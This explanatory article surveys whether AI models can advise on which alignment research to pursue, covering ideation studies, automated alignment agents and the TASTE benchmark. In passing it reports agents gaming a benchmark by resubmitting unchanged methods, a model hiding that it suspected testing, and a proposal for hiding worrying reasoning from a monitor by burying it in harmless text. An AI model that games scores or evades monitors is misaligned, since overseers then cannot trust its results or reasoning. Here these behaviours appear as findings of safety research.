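# AI assistants as advisors on which alignment research to pursue

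## What is being asked when a researcher asks an AI what to work on?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. Alignment researchers have more questions than they can pursue, and some now ask an AI model what to study next, what is wrong with a plan, or which of several plans to work on for the coming months. The model is then an advisor, because it suggests, criticizes or ranks options and someone else decides. Some AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as search and code execution, pick safety projects on their own.

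Much of the field's daily work is concrete. *Alignment*, a page about the alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists two main lines of work. One is developing training methods, environments and datasets meant to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest. The other is evaluation and oversight, which means testing whether models stay honest and harmless across many circumstances and building safety structures around them.

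Another line of research, interpretability, studies what happens inside the model. A language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Applying the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

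Each of these lines contains many research directions, meaning questions or families of questions that a person or team commits months of work to. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) why it had changed direction. Its main aim had long been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Another reason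 was a run of incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, after which the company needed to explain why its models had acted as they did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly obstruct AI going well, preferring those that suit its strengths.

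Choosing what alignment research to pursue depends on forecasts, such as how much of a model's reasoning will stay readable and whether a full understanding of neural networks could come in time to be useful. A researcher who asks an AI what to work on is asking for such forecasts, usually without spelling them out.

### Three jobs and two settings

Three researchers with six months and a modest computing budget might tell a model that they want to catch AI systems that hide their reasoning, and ask what they should do.

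The model begins by suggesting. It returns a dozen candidate projects; this step, the production of ideas before anyone chooses or tests them, goes by the name of ideation. Three of the twelve appeal to the team:

- train a detector on a model's activations, to flag the moments when the model recognizes a test;
- measure how hard a problem models of different sizes can solve without writing anything down;
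- plant a secret in a model, and see which auditing methods dig it out.

The worst failure at this stage is leaving the best project out of the twelve, because the researchers have no easy way to find out that it's missing.

They like the detector, so they write a research proposal, a short plan stating the problem, question, approach and expected result, and ask the model to criticize it. A good critic would look at where the training examples come from. If the team labels a moment as "recognizes a test" only when the tested model writes that it suspects one, the detector learns from cases where the model already states its suspicion and no detector is needed. A poor critic would ask for more baselines and a larger sample, which is advice that fits nearly any proposal. A worse one would invent a fatal flaw and talk the team out of a good project.

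With the detector plan repaired, the team asks the model to rank the three projects, but doesn't say what standard to use. A judge who wants a clear result would put the planted secret first, because the researchers know the right answer in advance, but one who doubts that planted secrets resemble those a model might form by itself would rank it lower. If the model returns only an ordered list, the team can't tell which view decided the order. Skill at this sort of judgment is part of what researchers call research taste, and it takes experiments to find out whether models have enough of it to tell strong safety proposals from weak ones.

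The team had also set the topic (hidden reasoning) and the time horizon (six months) before the model answered. Without either constraint, the model would have faced a far larger choice, closer to the one that Anthropic's interpretability team made.

In this story people read every answer and could reject any part of it. In the other setting an agent receives a budget and a broad goal, and picks the project itself. It still has to produce candidates, look for their flaws and rank them, but it does so in the middle of a long run, and the people in charge may see only the finished experiment. To see the eleven ideas it dropped, somebody would have to open a log. Some arrangements fall in between. If a person picks from an agent's shortlist of three, the person makes the final choice, but the agent has already made nearly all the earlier ones. How much of the choice people should hand over is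 a separate dispute, and an old one by the field's standards.

### Early plans for AI help, 2022 to 2023

In March 2022, when GPT-3 was the familiar language model and models were far weaker than today's, a small group that wanted to build tools for alignment researchers asked them how they worked and what slowed them down. Only 22 people replied. They spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming, although those who did interpretability or programming spent far more time on code. They complained that there were too many papers and that writing and coding were slow. They also found it hard to come up with new ideas and to tell which direction to take. One respondent thought the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good.

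The organizers then described hypothetical tools and told respondents to assume that they worked. Many strongly agreed that an AI version of their favorite alignment researcher, giving feedback on their drafts, would make them more productive. A copy of the field's main forum with posts by GPT attracted less interest. So in 2022, respondents wanted a critic at least as much as a source of ideas. A few also raised a worry that now seems well founded, that making writing easier would bury good ideas under poorly thought-out ones.

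On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the field debates, people disagreed about whether such help could ever reach the hard parts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that it could not do so safely, because a system able to solve those parts would have to understand how to control minds and would therefore already be dangerous. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, saw some value in autocomplete and better literature search but expected subtle failures as people asked the AI for more than that. Ethan Perez thought it was an open question whether models would become useful for alignment before or after they became deceptive, and wanted tools ready for use with stronger models. Richard Ngo saw AI assistance less as a plan than as a description of what would happen anyway, since the most likely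 path to superintelligence already involved a lot of it. Much of the disagreement was about whether models would become useful for this work before they became dangerous.

In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced Superalignment, an OpenAI team that planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

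Researchers already ask AI models for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When these scientists explored directions, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When they developed a specific research question, they typically brought their own question or idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The invented team used the model in much the same way. According to OpenAI's summary page for the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

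Everyone in the sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so people with no interest in AI are missing. The comparison by field covers seven sciences but not alignment research, and the closest of the seven is computer science. Alignment researchers may well use these models differently, because they study the models' failures for a living.

### Why cheaper execution raises the stakes of choosing

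Carrying out a research task takes much less human work than it did a year ago, at least inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, tracks how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. The table gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

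| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% at writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The tasks are also only parts of projects, and an agent that can finish an afternoon's work may or may not be good at choosing what a team should do for six months.

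When AI agents speed up testing, choosing the right projects matters less only if the capacity to test ideas grows faster than the number of ideas. Suppose a team has 20 candidate projects and can test 5. If agents double its capacity and the list stays the same, the team can test half the candidates, and a poor ranking does less harm than before. But models also make it easier to come up with ideas. If the list grows to 200, the team can test only one in twenty, and a poor ranking does more harm than it did without agents.

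*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with records of how people use Google's Gemini models. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported a tilt toward safer questions, which is a change in what they study as well as how fast. These are self-reports, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

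The result carries over to alignment only in part. Most alignment experiments run on computers, so a shortage of laboratory benches hardly matters, but the work of checking AI output still does. Codreanu told Hall that of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas at the top of the list of questions for policymakers and science funders.

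A bad choice still costs money, too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes. At the median rate, ten working days on a badly chosen question use $24,000 worth of agents. Safety work makes up a growing part of this activity. OpenAI's count of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

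### Why alignment is a hard case

Codreanu told Hall that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but checking a prediction about what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. That test is slow, but it gives an answer. Many alignment questions, by contrast, are hard-to-verify tasks, in which no proof, test or score can settle the result, so people must judge it.

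The main reason is that the systems in question often do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. On that view, a method that works on every model available today has passed only the easier part of its test. The invented team could build its detector, catch nine out of ten planted secrets, and still not know whether the detector would work on a model capable of noticing it.

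Even when a score exists, it may not measure what the researcher wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could score their method exactly on how well the second model rebuilt the activation. That score does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true to what the model is computing, so they had to check their findings independently. They also tried the method on a model that researchers had misaligned on purpose, where an investigator's conclusion can be marked right or wrong. Alignment research contains a fair number of problems with checkable answers like this, and an advisor can be tested on them.

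Checkable questions are attractive for reasons unrelated to their importance. They yield results within months, and it is easy to tell whether the advice to pursue them was good. An advisor that favored them would look good on any near-term test, and it might even be right. evhub uses a chart by Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic, that sets out different levels of difficulty for the alignment problem. The value of a research direction depends heavily on which level is correct. Steady work on the faults of present models may be enough if the problem is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, the better advice may be to spend years on a theory that produces nothing measurable in the meantime. Two researchers who disagree about the difficulty will judge the same recommendation differently, and settling their disagreement may require observations of models that nobody has built yet.

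## Are the research ideas that models propose any good?

The quality of a model's ideas depends partly on how people ask for them. The hypothetical team typed one question and read one answer. Most studies of ideation instead use a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and steps that people build around a model for longer tasks. A typical scaffold gives the model recent papers to read and has it write many drafts in parallel. A judge then scores the drafts, and only the best goes forward. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

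If one draft in fifty is good, the chance that at least one of 80 independent drafts is good is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. In practice the gain is smaller, because drafts repeat one another and 80 of them may hold far fewer than 80 ideas. A person or model also has to recognize the good one. A judge that picks at random will pick a good draft 2% of the time, the same as if there were only one draft.

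### From 80 drafts to three

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, needed realistic safety proposals for experienced researchers to judge, and they built a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.6 to write them. It works like this:

1. The raw material is 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit safety lab) and the UK AI Security Institute pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Opus 4.6 reads each proposal and works backwards to a question that could have prompted it. People remove questions that are vague or give away the original idea, and add some of their own.
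2. For each question, the model runs 20 times in parallel and writes four proposals per run, which makes 80. Most runs start from summaries of relevant papers, and the summaries vary so that the drafts will too.
3. A grader, also Opus 4.6, keeps the best of each four, leaving 20. It grades every set five times in shuffled order, because the position of a proposal on the page affects its grade.
4. A model compares each survivor with all the human proposals, on a scale from 1 (a different area of safety) to 5 (the same proposal). The highest resemblance it finds becomes the survivor's quality score.
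5. An agent picks three of the 20, weighing that score against variety, while a person comments on the variety.
6. The model expands each of the three to 400–500 words and compresses it again to 200–250. It does this ten times over, and a judge picks the best version.

Baig and colleagues found that rewarding resemblance to existing work raised the quality of the proposals, in their own judgment, but made them less novel. To prevent copying, they showed the writing model summaries of only two human proposals, neither of them the source of the question. A researcher in an area where nobody has yet written good proposals would have nothing to compare the model's proposals against. The grader is another weak point, since even the best model on the paper's main test picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred only 60% of the time.

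The writing model's instructions, which run to several pages, tell it to reason backwards from a good outcome for advanced AI to the problems that need work today, and not to value novelty for its own sake. They also list bad habits, such as skipping the hardest step or proposing to study a failure that nobody has seen. They put special emphasis on inventing categories to organize ideas, which they describe as the most common and most damaging habit in model-written proposals.

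Ten safety researchers then scored the results from 1 to 5. Even though the scaffold had already discarded 77 drafts out of 80, 49% of the 1,071 scores were a 1 or a 2. The scale defines a 1 as a typical idea for a language model, and a 2 as a surprisingly good one that would still be weak for a human. Another 37% were a 3, the level of something a junior research fellow might pitch over lunch. Only 2% were a 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The raters knew that a model had written everything they read, and the scale's definitions of its lowest scores mention language models, which may have lowered the scores.

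It isn't obvious that such scaffolds produce better proposals than simply asking a model. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 blind comparisons between proposals from 14 models and five published scaffolds. They ran each scaffold on both DeepSeek V3.2 and the older GPT-4o. On DeepSeek V3.2, the AI-Researcher scaffold scored 177 rating points above the bare model, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 73% of comparisons between the two. The other four scaffolds all scored below the bare model, even though one of them used eight times as much text. The test put scaffolds at a slight disadvantage, because every system worked from the same list of titles and abstracts with search switched off. Two experts who compared the same pair agreed only about 57% of the time, but dropping half of the experts barely changed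 the overall ranking.

### The 2024 study: novel on paper

The best-known comparison of model and human research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but the study still matters for its design and for what happened next. The 104 participants were researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from. Every idea was for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics, including safety.

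The model worked inside a scaffold of the kind described above. For each topic, it retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The model then ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament. In each round, it compared pairs of ideas with similar scores and gave a point to the better one. The researchers had earlier tested this ranker on pairs of old conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper 71% of the time.

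People and models write differently, so removing names isn't enough to hide who wrote a proposal. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. The first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

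Reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up under three statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be noise. The overall scores were nearly equal. A third group of ideas, which the first author picked by hand from the model's output, scored higher on every measure than the ideas the model ranked highest. Only 17 of the 49 handpicked ideas were also among the model's top-ranked ideas.

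The model outscored the middling ideas of good researchers. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared how they sorted the best ideas from the worst, the groups agreed 56% of the time. Conference reviewers, who read finished papers, agree 66% to 72% of the time on the same measure. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and how novel they found an idea, and were almost unrelated to how feasible they thought it was.

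### The 2025 sequel: what happened when people did the work

An idea that sounds new may still fail when somebody tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each from the earlier study, 19 by people and 24 by the model, without saying which was which. They assigned the ideas at random within topics the researchers knew. The researchers had three months to carry out the project and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiment but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind.

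| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on all four measures, while the human ideas kept most of their scores. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on every measure. They also ended up scoring below the human ideas, but this is less certain. The gap in final scores is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if each review counts as a separate observation, but it isn't significant on any measure if each idea counts as one observation. Counting by idea is safer, because several reviewers read each paper and their scores for it are not independent.

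Expert reviewers were so wrong the first time because, without results to look at, they tend to assume that the method will work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that everything depended on this. When another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was executed, it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, so its score fell. Once reviewers had results, they also noticed faults that had been in the plan all along, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or high computing costs.

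A proposal can also earn credit for work that nobody ends up doing. One AI idea about cultural role-play called for native speakers to rate the model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the substitution. Researchers made the same kind of change to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. These changes explain only a small part of the drop, because the result holds without those six ideas.

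Selection probably adds to the effect. The AI ideas had won a tournament whose judge read only proposals, so the scaffold favored ideas that read well on paper, and some of that advantage was bound to disappear when the ideas were tested. The human ideas did not go through such a filter. *HindSight* (2026) offers similar evidence about novelty. It compared 200 generated ideas with papers that came out later and found that the more novel a model judge had rated an idea, the less likely it was to match a real paper (a correlation of −0.29). This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a truly original idea would also match nothing.

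Both studies by Si's group dealt with prompting techniques, which are easy to try and show results quickly if they work. Only six of the 43 executed projects were about safety, two based on human ideas and four on AI ideas. The evidence is therefore much better on whether reviewers can trust a promising plan than on whether today's models have good ideas about alignment.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

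*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested six newer models in November 2026, most of them small or mid-range, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It gave agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals resembled the human papers only 18% as often as the human papers resembled one another.

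Research ideas can be good even if they differ from what most researchers pursue, so Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers score 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals from the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but 9 points lower on expected success. Proposals that resembled no published paper scored 26 points below the papers on expected success, compared with 15 points below for proposals that resembled one, so the reviewers did not see them as opportunities the field had overlooked.

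These results look much like those from 2024 and 2025, with proposals that are well written but have doubtful prospects. But the comparison favors the humans, because their papers describe work that had already gone well enough to publish. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. None of the six models is a frontier model, so the results may understate what the best systems can do.

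### Two model-written proposals in a real competition

Baig and colleagues also tested model-written safety proposals in a real selection process. In December 2025 they used an earlier scaffold, built on a deep-research tool, to generate 40 proposals in AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even when they work against the people in charge. One author read all 40 and shortlisted three, and two colleagues chose two of those. After reformatting and light edits, the two proposals went into the first selection round for the January 2026 cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program, alongside proposals from full-time researchers. The selectors did not know that a model had written any of the proposals.

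One proposal ranked 37th out of 74, and the other came last. Nobody noticed that either was the work of a model.

The proposal that came last was about chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answer. The plan was to collect changes to the format of that reasoning, sort them into four categories, test them on existing benchmarks, and see which ones combine well. The middling proposal was about a narrower question, whether a model can write its reasoning so that another model's summary for a human overseer leaves out the worrying parts. It included three specific tricks, such as burying the worrying part in pages of harmless text, with the acknowledged drawback that a failed attack would be hard to interpret.

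Baig and colleagues do not report why the selectors ranked the proposals as they did, but the one that came last opens with a taxonomy, which the instructions for their later scaffold warn against most strongly. Three safety researchers had chosen that proposal as one of the best two of 40, so having people pick from a model's list does not guarantee quality either.

The trial shows that a model-written safety proposal can pass for human work and rank in the middle of a strong field. But two proposals are far too few to estimate how good such ideas usually are, and the model that wrote them is about a year old. Baig and colleagues think that some extra work on the scaffold, followed by human selection, can produce proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones when given up to 30 minutes to read them. They take this partly as a sign that models can have good research ideas, and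 partly as a sign that 30 minutes is too short to judge one.

They also ran two larger comparisons, with proposals of about 500 words. In one, researchers chose between the scaffold's proposals and paraphrased human ones. In the other, they chose between the scaffold's proposals and ones that Opus 4.6 wrote without it. The scaffold won about half the time in both. Baig and colleagues do not conclude that the model matches humans or that the scaffold adds nothing. Researchers who judged the same pair agreed only about half the time, so their votes carried almost no information, and any two sets of proposals would have come out even. The researchers had not recorded how confident they were or discussed their disagreements, both of which improved agreement elsewhere in the project. The rules for making the proposals look alike may also have favored the model by limiting what sort of idea could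 appear.

### When a benchmark decides

The alternative to judging a proposal by reading it is to try the idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten faults with existing public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model of two to seven billion parameters.

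Each of the five agents reads a shared survey of the literature, proposes a method and writes it up before seeing any result. A second model checks the code for rule-breaking, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The training then runs for about half an hour on one chip, and the score goes to a leaderboard and a forum that all the agents can read. The agent then repeats the cycle. For most faults, the agents tried more than 150 methods.

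A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closes. If the untrained model answers honestly 60% of the time and the trained one 90%, the method has closed (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the gap. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their scores, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 80%, 80% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. If a method doesn't improve the result on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

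The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements largely held up in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

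For comparison, 28 AI safety researchers spent up to eight hours devising a method. They had an average of 2.5 years in the field, and each had published on one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic puts the margin on deception at 20%. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour in computing, against $150 for a researcher.

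Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The human researchers submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents could watch a method fail and repair it. The chance to make repairs matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so neglecting a single benchmark reduces an otherwise good idea's score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it overstates how good the method is. Monitors caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in most of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping the noise would give it a higher score.

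Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and drop it only after a fair try. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own starting point. Surprisingly, the two groups ended up with similar scores, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

One explanation is that the agents would have found the same ideas anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both rely on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both drew on published work, and every run began with the same literature review. That review seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues removed it in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they did only one run with the review and one without.

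When a fault is well defined and can be scored quickly, an experienced researcher's suggestion of a method appears to add little to what the agents find on their own. The experiment does not test researchers' suggestions about which problem to work on, because people chose the ten faults, selected the benchmarks and checked them before any agent started work.

### How far the result reaches beyond benchmarks

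An earlier Anthropic experiment, also from 2026, shows how much results depend on the score. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Anthropic reports that they recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher, against 23% for two researchers who spent seven days on the problem. But The Decoder reported that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data. When Anthropic tried their methods on other tasks, the best one recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in computer code. Anthropic said the problem was unusually well suited to automation because a single number measured success.

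Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using hidden tests and several benchmarks for each fault, and their methods transferred better. They also tried a setup closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap on the same ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. Both figures cover only those ten faults and come from an audit that only approximates how a model behaves in use.

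Most open questions in alignment have no such score. There is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has discovered, or for one that seemed too mild in present models to measure but could become dangerous in later ones. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each method also takes days and searching through 150 of them becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and suggest that models might learn to predict which faults will appear next and which experiments are worth running.

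The invented team's three projects include some work that can be scored and some that can't. Agents could search for the auditing method that finds the most planted secrets, or tune the detector against labeled examples. But better scores wouldn't resolve the earlier doubts about how realistic the planted secrets are and where the detector's labels come from.

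## Can models tell a strong safety proposal from a weak one?

When no benchmark can score an idea, somebody has to read the proposals and choose. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues released The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE), which tests how well models do this. A model reads two safety proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher rated higher. Its score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the researcher's choice, so guessing gives 50%.

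Baig and colleagues argue that human judgment has to serve as the right answer because nobody carried out the projects. But people often disagree, so the team looked for pairs of proposals on which researchers agree, and found few.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The scaffold built around Claude Opus 4.6 supplied three proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety protocol's designers never thought to test. One proposal was to measure whether a model working inside a monitoring system, where it can notice the system's delays and other side effects, attacks the system more successfully than a model that has only read the specification.

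The ten judges came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and Constellation, a research center. They had six months to four years of experience. They were told to think like a mentor picking projects for two research fellows with four months, to overlook easily fixed faults such as a poor choice of dataset, and to call two proposals equal when unsure. They were also told to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge the idea itself.

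Four researchers handled each question, in two rounds:

1. Each researcher worked alone, with 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour on the same five questions, talking through its disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

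The two pairs never spoke to each other, so the scores from one pair can serve as a check on the other's.

The first round produced almost no agreement. When one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared the preference 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement rose only for preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, where it reached 68%. Before the discussion, strongly confident researchers had agreed with the other pair 59% of the time, and averaging their scores with their partner's gave 57%, so discussion raised agreement on these preferences more than averaging did.

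Agreement rose again when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The common scale also let them compare proposals written for different questions, and these pairs made up most of the final set. For these pairs, the two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

At this stage 166 pairs remained, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in 18.

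Researchers very rarely had a clear preference between answers to the same question. With three pairs per question and four researchers judging each, the study collected about 540 judgments. Only 19, about one in 28, passed both the confidence and the score rules. TASTE therefore tests models on the minority of cases that a researcher found easy. The invented team also needed a comparison of answers to the same question when it asked for a ranking of three projects on hidden reasoning.

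On the final 92 pairs, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one outside score for each proposal and checked which was higher, leaving out seven pairs that gave only ties. The estimate depends somewhat on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when those pairs were chosen at random. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which is the figure Baig and colleagues report in their summary.

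### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability (how doable a project is) and novelty | 21% |
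| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which a conversation can often fix. Another 44% came from the first two causes, which careful reading will not remove. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety training) leave detectable traces. One ranked it first as the simplest place to start. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a proposal that fitted with research in which jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

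If an AI advisor had matched the first researcher's judgment perfectly, the second researcher would have thought its advice was bad. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies ask researchers only about their own narrow specialties, which should reduce the gaps in knowledge and perhaps some of the differences in expectation. Specialists might still disagree about how much to value novelty.

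### How close the models came to guessing

Each of 19 models read the researchers' instructions and two proposals, then gave a probability that the first had scored higher. Each model judged every pair four times, with the proposals in both orders and with and without the original questions. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's four probabilities to get one verdict per pair.

| Accuracy on the 92 pairs | Models |
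|---|---|
| 60% | Claude Fable 5 |
| 58–59% | Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 |
| 54–56% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 51–52% | Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 48–49% | Claude Opus 4.7 and three versions of GPT-5.6 |
| 41–46% | GLM 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A model that guessed on every pair would be right half the time on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored at the edge of that range, and all the other models scored inside it.

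The top score is even less impressive because it is the best of 19. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would be expected to score about 60%. The standard deviation of the 19 scores is 5.1 points, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

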